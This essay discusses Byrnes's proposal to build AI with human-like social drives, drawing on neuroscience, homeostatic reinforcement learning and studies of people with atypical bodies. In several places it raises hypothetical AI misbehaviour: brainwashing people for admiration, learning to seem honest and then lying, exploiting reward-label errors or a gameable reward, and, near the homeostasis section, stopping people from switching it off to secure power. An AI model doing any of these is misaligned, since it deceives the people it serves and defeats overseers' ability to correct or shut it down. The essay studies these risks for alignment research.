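But approval reward can also produce dangerous desires. An AI that wanted as much admiration as possible might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes puts his hope in pride, because people can be proud of how they are acting now, not only of the results. For example, some people try to act in ways a favourite cartoon character would approve of, and they can't get that approval by brainwashing the character, who doesn't exist. It is a separate question whether an AI would keep such pride when nobody could punish it.

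The AI would need both kinds of reward in some balance. Byrnes argues that a workable balance should exist, because the sympathy reward would make the AI maximise pleasure ruthlessly if it were extremely strong and would have no effect if it were extremely weak. At some strength in between, the reward should be useful without overriding everything else. He grants that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right balance.

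The right setting might also change as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose an AI scores each plan by multiplying the pleasure it would produce by a sympathy strength, s, and then adding the pride it would take in the plan. Drugging everyone would produce 1,000 units of pleasure and lower the AI's pride by 50 units, so the AI refuses if s is below 0.05. If it then invents a drug that produces a million units of pleasure with the same loss of pride, it refuses only if s is below 0.00005. At that setting, a friend's everyday happiness would hardly matter to it. The problem would go away if pride ruled out some plans no matter how much pleasure they would produce, but Byrnes has not shown how to build an AI with that kind of pride.

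### Two routes to a virtue

Approval reward would make an AI honest only if the AI took pride in honesty itself, not in something that resembles it. Byrnes describes two ways that pride can develop, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's best friends and favourite celebrities love wine. His friends are pleased with him when he talks about wine, and he finds that rewarding. He starts to imagine their approval when he is alone, and being a connoisseur becomes part of how he sees himself.

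On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine. Seeing other people enthuse about it excites him, and he comes to admire them. He then wants their approval, and they approve of connoisseurs. Byrnes suspects that Bob's own delight in wine also affects his sense of how others feel when he talks about it. An extreme case is an eight-year-old Byrnes knows, who begs an adult to watch him win a video game and beams even though the adult says he doesn't care. Byrnes used to explain this as a false belief that other people share one's tastes. He now leans toward some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which would be better for his plan because a very intelligent AI would soon correct a false belief.

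Byrnes doubts that the person-first route would make an AI honest. Suppose the AI wants the approval of a man, Hugh. He sometimes approves when it has been honest and sometimes when it has only seemed honest. The AI is in much the same position as the CoinRun agent, whose training rewards fitted two different goals. Byrnes expects the AI to first learn to seem honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how it comes across. It would then lie whenever lying was a better way to get his approval.

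Byrnes prefers to start from an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. By the desire-first route, the AI would come to take pride in being honest and clear with other people. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, and admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. He calls such an AI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people its conclusions even if they didn't want to hear them.

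It is doubtful that wanting to understand things oneself leads to wanting other people to understand them. A fraudster, for example, may hate being confused but enjoy confusing others. Byrnes relies on admiration and cross-talk to link the two desires, but he is unsure how the cross-talk works, or whether the AI would need humanlike emotions of its own. He concedes the scheme is so convoluted that nobody would think of it without the human example.

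The AI would still need some approval from real people, if only because it has to share its insights with them. Byrnes notes that developers could choose whom it admires, whereas parents cannot stop their teenagers from admiring bad people.

### Leaving out spite

Byrnes sees no need for an AI to enjoy anyone's suffering or to pick fights. Sympathy for the victims and the ability to plan would be enough even for stopping a bully. In the formula above, designers would keep F above zero for everyone, so schadenfreude and provocation would never occur.

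Byrnes thinks people use what they have learned from their own feelings to sense what others feel. If so, an AI that had never felt spite might misread people who do. He suggests giving it a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, or finding a workaround that doesn't imitate the brain. One reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suspected that friendship and enmity come from the same processes, so a more capable AI would increasingly resist attempts to separate them. The reader gave no experimental evidence for this.

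Spite may also be useful. Another reader asked Byrnes why people who want approval would start punishing rule-breakers before anyone had learned that doing so makes a good impression. Byrnes replied that punishment starts with enmity. If Beth pushes for sushi when her sister Alice wants pizza, Alice gets angry and starts to treat her as an enemy. Onlookers learn that people get angry at what they oppose, so getting angry at liars becomes a way to show one's friends that one values honesty. If Byrnes is right, an AI that could never see anyone as an enemy would lack the anger that first leads people to enforce norms, and would have to learn to enforce them some other way.

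Separating sympathy from the desire for approval would be harder, because in Byrnes's theory the same circuit produces both, and no setting controls just one. Designers would have to control the AI's experiences instead. Byrnes expects that an AI could learn sympathy by watching videos of people, but would need live contact to learn to want approval, since people in a video don't react to the AI.

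Experiments on mice give some reason to expect side effects from this kind of editing. Cindy Yang and colleagues (2013) destroyed a small group of cells in the hypothalamus of male mice, which then fought and mated less. Hyosang Lee and colleagues (2014) used light to activate a largely overlapping group of cells. Weak stimulation made males mount other mice, and strong stimulation made them attack. Fighting in mice is only a rough stand-in for human spite, and an engineer can edit code more precisely than a researcher can destroy cells, though that precision is only useful if the engineer knows what each part of the code does.

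### Social circuits in rodents

The best evidence for an inborn social drive concerns loneliness, which Byrnes would leave out. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025), in Dulac's laboratory, found one group of neurons that drives an isolated mouse to seek company and another that becomes active when the mouse rejoins others and signals that the need has been met. The two groups work rather like hunger and fullness. Satisfying the need required touch. Isolation also affected some strains of mice more than others, which suggests that genes influence the drive's strength. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk cites a study from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, which found a different hypothalamic circuit that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating.

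Studies of helping come closer to sympathy. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would free a trapped stranger if it belonged to a strain they had lived with, but generally not if the strain was unfamiliar. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. If an AI's sympathy worked the same way, whom it helped would depend partly on whom it grew up with. Wenjian Sun and colleagues (2025) found that mice tend to an unconscious companion by licking it and pulling its tongue, which opens its airway and helps it recover. Neurons in the hypothalamus that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, contribute to this behaviour.

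None of this research shows that Byrnes's circuit exists. He points out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that a rat might help another simply because it finds the squeak of a contented rat rewarding. Even in rodents, the enemy half of the circuit has less support than the friend half, because when he wrote, Byrnes knew of no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate.

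### Inferring rewards from a brain

To copy the human reward function, engineers would need to know what it is. Mineault and colleagues list several ways to infer it, including training artificial networks on different tasks, working backward from behaviour, and comparing species. Researchers can also record dopamine signals or trace the circuits directly. The results of each method fit more than one possible reward function.

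Researchers try to infer the brain's objective by training artificial networks on different objectives and checking which network's internal activity best matches brain recordings. Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models with very different objectives matched the brain almost equally well when other factors were the same. The images a model had trained on made more difference. So this method cannot yet single out one objective even for vision, where the data are far better than for social motives. The result also suggests that similar experience can give two learners similar internal activity even when their objectives differ.

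Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions are consistent with any given behaviour, including one that rewards nothing, since every action is then equally good. Under Byrnes's theory, this problem is worse for social rewards. A woman who takes soup to a sick friend might be acting from sympathy or from a wish for approval. Even if she gave it anonymously, an observer couldn't tell which, because on his account she can also be rewarded for imagining how others would admire her.

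Dopamine recordings might seem to avoid this problem, because many dopamine neurons respond to the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected. In a simple model, the signal equals the reward just received, plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected a moment ago. Suppose a man talking to a distracted friend expects a reward of 0.2. The friend turns toward him and then either smiles or doesn't. Two different reward functions would produce exactly the same dopamine signals:

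| Event | Reward under A | Reward under B | Dopamine signal under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend turns toward him | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The friend then smiles | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The friend doesn't smile | 0 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Under A, only the smile is rewarding, and the turn raises his expectation from 0.2 to 0.7. Under B, the turn is also rewarding, and his expectation of later reward stays at 0.2. Both functions give a total of 1 when the friend turns and smiles, and 0 when the friend turns without smiling. They would therefore teach the same behaviour in any conversation that continues to its end. But if engineers gave B to an AI that could end a conversation at any time, the AI could collect 0.5 each time by getting someone's attention and then leaving.

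Real dopamine signals are also more varied than this model assumes. Marblestone notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which respond to different aspects of the fly's internal state. In songbirds, the signals that correct a bird's mistakes when it practises alone are suppressed when it sings to a mate. A researcher who recorded only the practice sessions would misunderstand what the bird's brain rewards.

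Tracing circuits could help with some of these ambiguities by showing what feeds into a reward signal. For instance, a connection to that signal from an inborn detector of faces turning toward the animal would support B. But researchers have a complete wiring map of the fly brain and nothing close to one of the human brain. Byrnes plans to look for indirect evidence in personality research. He thinks people's personalities differ largely because their inborn drives differ in strength, so how traits vary together may show which drives exist.

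### Rival accounts of social motives

Byrnes mentions Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, who attribute much of human social behaviour to the pursuit of prestige, which is often unconscious. He thinks this theory explains less than its supporters believe. If they are right, though, copying human social motives would be very dangerous, because an AI that cared about prestige above all would have a strong reason to manipulate the people whose admiration it wanted.

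The psychologist Daniel Batson defends nearly the opposite view. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he argues that feeling sympathy or compassion for someone in need makes people want that person's welfare as an end in itself. Byrnes can agree about the goal, since in his account people come to want a friend's happiness for its own sake. They differ more over why people don't look away. Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend when ignoring them would stop the bad feeling. Part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining how compassionate they look.

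In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, students watched a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Among students who were free to leave after watching two of the ten trials, 91% of those who believed the woman was similar to them offered to take her place, compared with 18% of those who believed she was different. There were only 11 students in each group. The result counts against the idea that people help only to end their own distress, since these students could have done that by leaving. Byrnes could reply that thinking about the woman would still have hurt after they left, or that they would have been ashamed of leaving. If Batson is right, sympathy might be enough to keep an AI from turning away from people who need help. On Byrnes's account, sympathy could itself give the AI a reason to turn away, and approval reward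 would have to counteract that.

In a third group of theories, norms have their own mental system. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms that lead people to learn the rules around them, obey those rules, and punish people who break them. Byrnes explains the same three tendencies mainly through approval and partly through enmity. If people have a separate norm system, an AI with only sympathy and approval would lack it, and might treat a rule as binding only when someone it admired cared about it.

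## Giving body-based rewards to an AI without a human body

Sympathy and approval reward both depend on what someone else feels, and no nerve carries that information. Genes can link a reward to falling blood sugar, a stroke on the skin or a face-like pattern on the retina because they lay down the nerves for those signals before birth. The grounding problem is that genes can't do the same for a learned concept such as "my friend is frightened". Yet people react to a friend's fear in ways that seem partly inborn. In Byrnes's account, the body links the concept to the reaction, and an AI may not have a body.

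### Concepts that genes cannot reach

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner compares genes to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn some concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which of its circuits will hold it, so the engineer can't write code in advance that finds the concept and counts the trees. Turner thinks genes can't locate a person's learned concept of death for the same reason. Genes can build a detector for cute faces, since they can specify connections to cells in the retina, but they can't build one for the thought of dying, of one's family, or of somebody's high status.

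Turner doubts that genes can locate a concept by specifying where it usually settles in the brain, because the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit produced, which Turner doesn't believe is the case. He puts the chance that genes reach several interesting concepts of this kind at about 3%, after earlier estimates of 4% and 8%.

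Genes could also specify a procedure, such as storing the face a baby sees most often and making that face rewarding. This would usually pick out a parent, including an adoptive one, but it would identify only a familiar face, not the concept of family. A reader of Turner's essay argued that the body ties the cortex's concepts to old, inborn circuits from the start, because these circuits regulate the body's reactions and the cortex learns to predict the resulting bodily signals. The reader gave the example of feeling fear in the body when thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon. Turner expected some of this to happen but knew of no evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

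If Turner is right, the inborn part of human motivation is fairly simple. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of shard theory, guesses that thousands of lines of pseudocode could describe the inborn reward circuits, while an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. Circuits that simple would be easier to copy, but an AI given them would have to get nearly all the detail of its values from its upbringing.

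### How a learned concept can trigger an inborn reaction

Byrnes accepts the difficulty, and in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) he proposes a way around it that relies on what he calls thought assessors. A thought assessor is a small part of the learning subsystem, probably in the striatum or amygdala, that learns to predict one inborn reaction from the thoughts currently in the cortex.

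Suppose a girl comes across a spider in a cellar. A detector in her brainstem responds to its skittering movement, and her heart races. The same circuits send a correction to the thought assessor for a racing heart. The assessor adjusts its connections so that the concepts then active in her cortex, such as the spider and its web, will predict the reaction next time. From then on, the prediction can set off the reaction by itself, so if her brother tells her there is a spider behind her, her heart races even though she hasn't seen it.

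In a discussion Byrnes posted under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, someone objected that on this theory she should also come to fear everything else present, including her brother and the fabric of her dress. Byrnes replied that attention jumps perhaps ten times a second. The detector pulls her attention to the spider, so she is thinking about little else when the assessor learns.

Reading another person's feelings takes a further step, which Byrnes describes in the same article. Suppose the girl also has an assessor that predicts a racing heart from her concepts of bodily feelings, and that it learns only while she pays attention to her own body. It learns the almost trivial fact that her heart races when she feels frightened.

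Now a terrified friend runs in. Inborn detectors for human faces and voices fire, and for a fraction of a second they shift her attention from her own body to the friend. Fear, the feeling that fits the friend, becomes active in her cortex. The assessor responds as it always has, with the signal for a racing heart. But the detectors for a fellow human are active too, so the steering subsystem can register the fear as the friend's and issue a penalty, without any gene having to specify the concept "my friend is frightened".

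Byrnes calls this brief reading a transient empathetic simulation. Ordinary empathy is slower and often deliberate. He thinks envy and schadenfreude depend on these simulations as much as compassion does. The simulations convey only feelings. The girl may know that her friend is looking at a saxophone, but the steering subsystem has no inborn use for that fact.

The girl's assessor learned from her own racing heart. An AI that had never had anything like a racing heart would have nothing to train such an assessor on. The AI might understand that her friend was frightened, but its reward function would still receive no signal.

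### Reward from meeting a need

A body also changes how much things are worth. Food is very rewarding to a starving animal and unpleasant to an overfull one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this idea a precise form. They define a drive, D, which measures how far the body is from its set point, the state it needs to maintain. Reward is the fall in D:

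reward = D before − D after

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10, and D is the square of the distance between its current energy and that set point. The same two units of food can then give very different rewards, depending on how much energy the animal has before it eats.

| Energy before and after eating | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
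| 10 to 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

In the versions of the formula that Keramati and Gutkin use to match animal behaviour, each bodily need affects how rewarding it is to meet the others. For example, D could be the square root of the sum of the shortfalls, each raised to the fourth power. An animal that lacks only energy still gets a reward of 20 for eating enough to raise its energy from 4 to 6. If it is just as short of water, the same food gives a reward of only about 11.5, because thirst now makes up much of D. So an engineer who copied only one human need would also change how strongly that need motivates the AI.

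Under this formula, an agent that doesn't care how soon rewards come has no reason to prefer eating now to starving first. Eating straight from 4 to 10 earns 36. Starving from 4 down to 0 loses 64, and then eating up to 10 earns 100, for the same total of 36. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward keeps an agent's body stable only if the agent values early rewards more than late ones. If each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's value, starving first earns only 26. An AI that planned patiently over decades would discount later rewards very little, so it would have little reason to avoid long spells far from its set points.

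Animals do some of what the theory predicts. In one experiment, a cue regularly came before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals' temperature fell less and less, because they learned to counteract the cooling in advance. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol and became too warm. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine signals, which respond differently to the taste of salt depending on whether the animal needs it.

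Small mistakes in copying a drive could matter a lot. If the set point in the table were 5 instead of 10, an animal at 8 would lose 16 by eating the food it needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, discusses research linking the loss of pleasure in depression to distortions of the drive that may lead people to avoid experiences they would otherwise find rewarding.

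### What a machine could need

A robot's battery is the obvious stand-in for hunger, since charge falls with use and an engineer can choose a level for the robot to return to. Processor temperature is a fair match for body temperature, because chips fail when they overheat. Computing power is harder to match. It might stand for energy, or perhaps wealth, but it has no natural point beyond which more does harm. An engineer could add such a point to the reward function, but the AI might still seek more computing power for its other goals.

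These quantities could rise and fall much as human needs do, but they would lack most of what goes with those needs in a child's life. A baby can't feed itself. Its milk comes with warmth, a voice and a face, and for years another person is usually there when its hunger is relieved, whereas a charging dock would supply only the relief.

Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s suggest that relief from hunger matters less than touch in attaching an infant to its caregiver. He gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, even when only the wire one gave milk. The isolated mice in Dulac's laboratory likewise needed touch before their loneliness eased. If humans are similar, an AI with a perfect copy of hunger but no copy of touch would lack much of what attaches a child to a caregiver.

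### Agents with something at stake

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that machines should have needs. In their view, a machine that must keep itself within certain limits to function has its own reason to prefer some outcomes to others. They thought this could lead to machines with something like feelings, and suggested soft robots with sensors throughout their bodies to detect damage.

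The body has to be vulnerable for this to work. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) call a body vulnerable if it becomes harder to look after as its condition worsens, as when a starving animal grows too weak to hunt. An AI in a data centre isn't vulnerable in this sense if technicians keep its power on regardless of what it does.

Giving a machine needs of its own doesn't make it care about the needs of others. Yoshida and Man tested this with pairs of simulated agents, modeled on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. At each step, the agent that controls the food either eats it or passes it to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. An agent with high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and the trial ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

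When the agent's reward came only from its own energy, it rarely shared food, and letting it see its partner's energy made almost no difference. It began to share when the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own. It then learned to pass food when its partner's energy was low, but only if it could see that energy; otherwise it passed more food than the partner needed.

Half of a partner's reward can be enough to make an agent feed the partner before itself. In the table of food rewards, feeding a partner from 4 to 6 would earn the giver 10, half of the partner's 20, while feeding itself from 8 to 10 would earn it 4. If both were at 4, it would feed itself first, because it would earn the full 20.

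The selfish agent's behaviour was predictable. Yoshida and Man's analysis shows that eating is always its best choice, because passing food doesn't benefit it and risks leaving it hungry. The experiment still clearly illustrates that an AI could know exactly what people need and have no motive to help.

Coupling an AI's drive to a person's has one advantage over Byrnes's sympathy reward: the coupled reward stops when the person reaches the set point. But someone would have to choose that set point, and the AI would want to hold people there even if they preferred something else. Patience would also cause trouble, because an AI that didn't discount future rewards at all would get the same total reward from helping someone today as from letting them suffer for ten years and then helping.

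In these trials the agent received its partner's state directly from the simulation, but in others it had to work out the state from an "expression", a set of five numbers that each agent displayed. It learned which of its own expressions went with which of its own states, applied the same rule to its partner, and shared food as it got better at this. This resembles Byrnes's account of how people read feelings, and it worked because both agents turned states into expressions in exactly the same way. A robot that shows a low battery with a blinking light would learn nothing from that light about what a pale face means.

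Giving curious agents needs might also stop them from settling into repetitive habits. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes to test this by making energy scarce, but so far he has only outlined the experiment.

They also carry risks, as a simulation of something like a bacterium in a dish shows. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, steered it with very simple controllers and gave them no reward for any behaviour. A controller's lifetime ran down twenty times more slowly near food, and when one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. In the first version of the dish, the controllers that spread pushed steadily backwards without using their sensors, which exploited a quirk of the simulated physics and kept the body just inside the feeding zone. After Shkolnikov changed the dish so that this trick no longer worked, controllers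 that used their sensors took over, and the share of time near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%.

These controllers changed by selection, not by learning from reward, and they were far too simple to have social motives. But the result is still a warning about survival drives, because selection favoured whatever kept the controllers going, including a trick Shkolnikov hadn't intended. A capable AI that needed electricity might find that stopping people from switching it off was the most reliable way to get it.

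### Three ways to label an emotion

An AI might not need a body if its reward function could identify the AI's concepts of human emotion in some other way. Byrnes considers three ways to do this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The AI could have humanlike emotions itself and recognise them in others, as the girl in the cellar does. Programmers could use interpretability research to find and label the concepts of emotion inside a trained AI. Or they could build the concepts by hand.

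He thinks all of these would benefit from a complete working model of human emotions and moods. Nobody has such a model, and he doesn't know how to get one soon. A full wiring map of a human brain might make one possible, but interpreting the map would take a great deal of work. He is unsure whether the fragments that exist now would be enough.

Byrnes doesn't separately object to giving the AI its own emotions, but Yoshida and Man's experiment suggests an objection. Their agents could recognise each other's internal states because they were built alike. An AI whose feelings came from a battery and a cooling system would have a poor basis for recognising human grief.

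He currently leans toward interpretability. An AI that watched enough videos of people would form concepts such as fear and embarrassment, because they help predict what people do next. Programmers could then look for these concepts in the trained AI, an advantage over genes, which can't inspect a brain after it has learned.

The AI keeps learning, which brings back the dilemma of over- and under-sculpting. Programmers who had labelled its concept of distress could keep using the label to train its desires, but the AI might exploit the label's mistakes. If they stopped, its desires might go out of date. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable at first sight. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating the AI's desires, since people's desires already develop that way, and rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values it cares about.

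Building the concepts by hand is close to what many evolutionary psychologists think genes do. Byrnes suspects the idea doesn't make sense. Writing a list of emotions is easy, but most of the work is relating each one to everything else, such as the sound of a shaking voice or someone having just lost a job. The AI would have to learn those relations from experience.

### Who counts as a fellow being

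Labelled emotions are useless unless the AI also recognises who has them. Inborn detectors can be very crude. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on an object it sees and then follows it around. This is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a thought assessor learns what the object looks like and then permanently stops learning, so the gosling never corrects a mistake.

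He thinks human detectors respond to things like faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. Through learning, the reactions they trigger reliably extend to family members and not to bacteria. People and cultures differ on the cases in between, and some people care about the feelings of flies. The boundary can also shift during a person's life. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay, or because friends do. Concern can also shrink, such as when people look away from suffering.

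If an AI's detectors left people out, the AI might be as indifferent to human welfare as most people are to the welfare of bacteria. Detectors that included too much might lead it to spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears instead of helping people. Byrnes speculates that adults once made a similar mistake, and that realistic images seemed alive to them before a cultural change in the Near East between about 1300 and 800 BC. This would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols.

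An AI might also meet many people only as text, with no face or voice to set off a detector. On Byrnes's theory, a human reader can feel for a stranger who writes a letter because the reader's thought assessors have had years of training on people who were physically present. An AI without that training might feel nothing for the people who write to it but a great deal for a cartoon mouse. Looser detectors would respond to more of the people it would otherwise miss, such as those with paralysed faces or synthetic voices, but also to more dolls and animated characters.

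Byrnes expects ordinary machine learning to be good enough to build detectors for human faces and speech, and he would reward the AI for paying attention to people. His gut feeling is that the detectors should respond to people but not animals, and that the AI should treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Animals would then have much less protection wherever treating them well requires a large sacrifice.

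## Moral and social development in people with unusual bodies

If people understand others' feelings partly through their own bodies, someone who has never felt pain should have trouble recognising pain in other people or caring about it. Researchers can't ethically remove a sense from a child to test this, so they study people born without one. These conditions are mostly rare, so the studies are small. Most studies also measure how well people understand others, which is easier to test than how much they care.

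### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand without noticing, because the nerve fibres that should carry the pain don't work. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied how such people judge pain in others. None of the 12 patients flinched at pinpricks or at heat of 50°C, according to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006).

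When the patients rated the pain of imagined events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, their answers matched those of people who feel pain. They also recognized pain in faces about as readily. But when they watched video clips of accidents in which nobody's face or voice showed pain, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, they rated the injuries as less painful on average, varied more in their ratings, and found the clips less upsetting.

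Patients with more general emotional empathy also judged others to be in more pain. The controls showed no such link, perhaps because they could draw on memories of being hurt regardless of how much they cared. This is weak evidence, from only 12 patients, but it suggests that an AI that had never felt pain might judge injuries accurately only if it already cared about the injured.

In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 controls while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that the insula and mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups, although many researchers had taken activity there as a sign that viewers were simulating the pain. Stronger activity went with stronger bodily arousal only in the controls. Danziger's team suggest that these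 regions respond to how distressing a sight is. The patients may have drawn on other kinds of suffering, such as grief or rejection.

*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports that people with three genetic forms of congenital insensitivity to pain can all feel emotional pain, so they have suffering of their own to draw on. They seem to lack one input to the brain systems that produce suffering but to have the systems themselves.

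The patients may differ from other people in more than pain. *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function* reports that one genetic form of insensitivity to pain changes how gentle touch feels. *Autism spectrum disorder in a boy with congenital insensitivity to pain* says that many children with another form, which also stops them sweating, have developmental delays and severe attention problems.

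### A childhood without touch

*Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes Kim, a woman in her forties who has never felt touch, warmth, cold or pain on her skin and has no normal sense of taste. She couldn't swallow until she was about six months old and was fed milk through a tube, so even feeding gave her little of what it gives other babies. Harlow's experiments with cloth and wire mothers had made touch look like the sense a child could least do without, and infant monkeys kept from all physical contact did badly even when they could see and hear other monkeys.

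Kim has a law degree, works in legal research, and still has friends from high school. Psychologists who assessed her at 44 found that she recognised emotions in herself and others and responded appropriately. She was mildly anxious, partly because her appendix could burst without her feeling it. Her questionnaire answers suggested a strong need for approval, so the motive that Byrnes attributes to approval reward can apparently develop without touch.

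Kim's case also bears on Byrnes's account of how people learn to read fear, which starts from a racing heart. When she is anxious, she notices racing thoughts and an urge to swallow and tighten her muscles, but she rarely reports a pounding heart. She still understands other people's emotions. This is consistent with Byrnes's theory, in which the training signal comes from circuits in the brainstem, because those circuits may well speed up her heart even though she can't feel it. Her case suggests that an AI could do without the feeling of a heartbeat if it had some equivalent of the brainstem's command.

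Mason and colleagues think Kim's parents connected with her through their gaze, their voices and carrying her, since she could sense the movement with her inner ear. They call her case conclusive evidence that social and emotional development doesn't require touch. One case is enough to show that a child can develop normally without touch, but not to show how often this would happen. The account of her early years is also based on medical records and her family's memories.

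Losing sensation later in life may have different effects. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that adults with complete spinal injuries scored lower on empathic concern than healthy people. But chronic pain, which often follows such an injury, may explain some of the difference.

### Faces and limbs that cannot imitate

A popular theory holds that people recognise an expression or gesture quickly and accurately by silently imitating it. People with Moebius syndrome have paralysed faces from birth and can't imitate a smile. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) gave 11 people with the syndrome five tests of reading faces, all hard enough to reveal small weaknesses. Two of the 11 did as well as people without the syndrome on every test.

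The low pass rate, two out of 11, partly reflects a strict standard. To pass a test, a person had to score no lower than 0.85 standard deviations below the average of highly educated young adults. About 80% of those adults would pass any one test, but if the tests were independent, only about a third would pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Many people with Moebius syndrome also have visual problems, which could make faces harder to read whether or not imitation helps. The two who passed could move their mouths and eyelids slightly, but far too little to copy the expressions they recognised.

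Other researchers think imitation may matter more. A later review, *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception*, describes conflicting results and argues that the earlier tests probably missed subtle difficulties. In *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation*, 13 children aged about nine had mild trouble recognising emotions, and their bodies responded less to other people's expressions. If Byrnes is right that arousal multiplies social reward, the weaker bodily response could matter more than the trouble recognising emotions.

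According to *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport in Interactions*, Bogart and Matsumoto found that 37 people with Moebius syndrome had no more depression or anxiety than 37 controls, but had lower social competence. This might be partly because other people find their faces hard to read.

People born without arms offer a similar test for gestures. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) showed eight of them clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. They needed to see no more of each clip than 27 controls did to recognise the action. The researchers then used clips that showed an actor only as 12 moving dots. The table leaves out one participant who also had no legs and did worse than the controls on both kinds of action.

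| Median number recognised, out of 20 | Arm actions | Other actions, such as walking backward |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without arms | 10 | 18 |
| Controls | 14 | 17 |

Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded from an earlier study of five people that vision alone was enough even for the dots, but they changed their minds after testing more people. The results resemble those for pain, where a lack of first-hand experience made little difference when the evidence was clear but mattered when the viewer had to infer what was missing. An AI without a body might likewise interpret a crying child in plain view well and a muffled sound from the next room badly.

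Recognising a gesture has little to do with morals, but distress at another person's injury is more relevant. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that pictures of an injured body part distress people born without that part, although they seem to infer the pain rather than feel something like it themselves.

### Blind children and deaf children

Researchers can compare blind and deaf children directly because both groups have taken false-belief tests. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* describes the standard one. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children typically begin to give the right answer, the basket, between ages three and five. The ability to work out what others believe, want or intend is called theory of mind.

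Early studies put blind children four to seven years behind sighted children in understanding other people's beliefs. *Affect in the dark* (Domenici, Collignon and Lettieri, 2025), a review of 82 studies, attributes at least part of the gap to tests designed for sighted children. In one test, a teapot turned out to contain sand, and the child had to predict what somebody else would expect to find in it. A blind child might know about teapots only from descriptions, and wonder whether they sometimes hold sand. One team that used touch and sound instead found a delay of 19 months, and others found no delay.

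Some of the delay may be real. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 116 children aged seven to ten. The 23 who were totally blind scored lower than the sighted children, and the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. But *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that delays occur mainly when the blindness has a neural cause. The same brain regions respond to other people's thoughts in adults blind from birth as in sighted adults. Domenici and colleagues report that there is hardly any research on blind people's empathy, though the existing studies suggest that blind adults have no particular lack of it.

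Blind children may catch up through language. Parents of blind infants often put their feelings and intentions into words more explicitly, according to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*. Many deaf children can see faces, but those whose parents are hearing and don't sign may go for years without a language they can fully perceive. Deaf children whose parents sign have one from birth.

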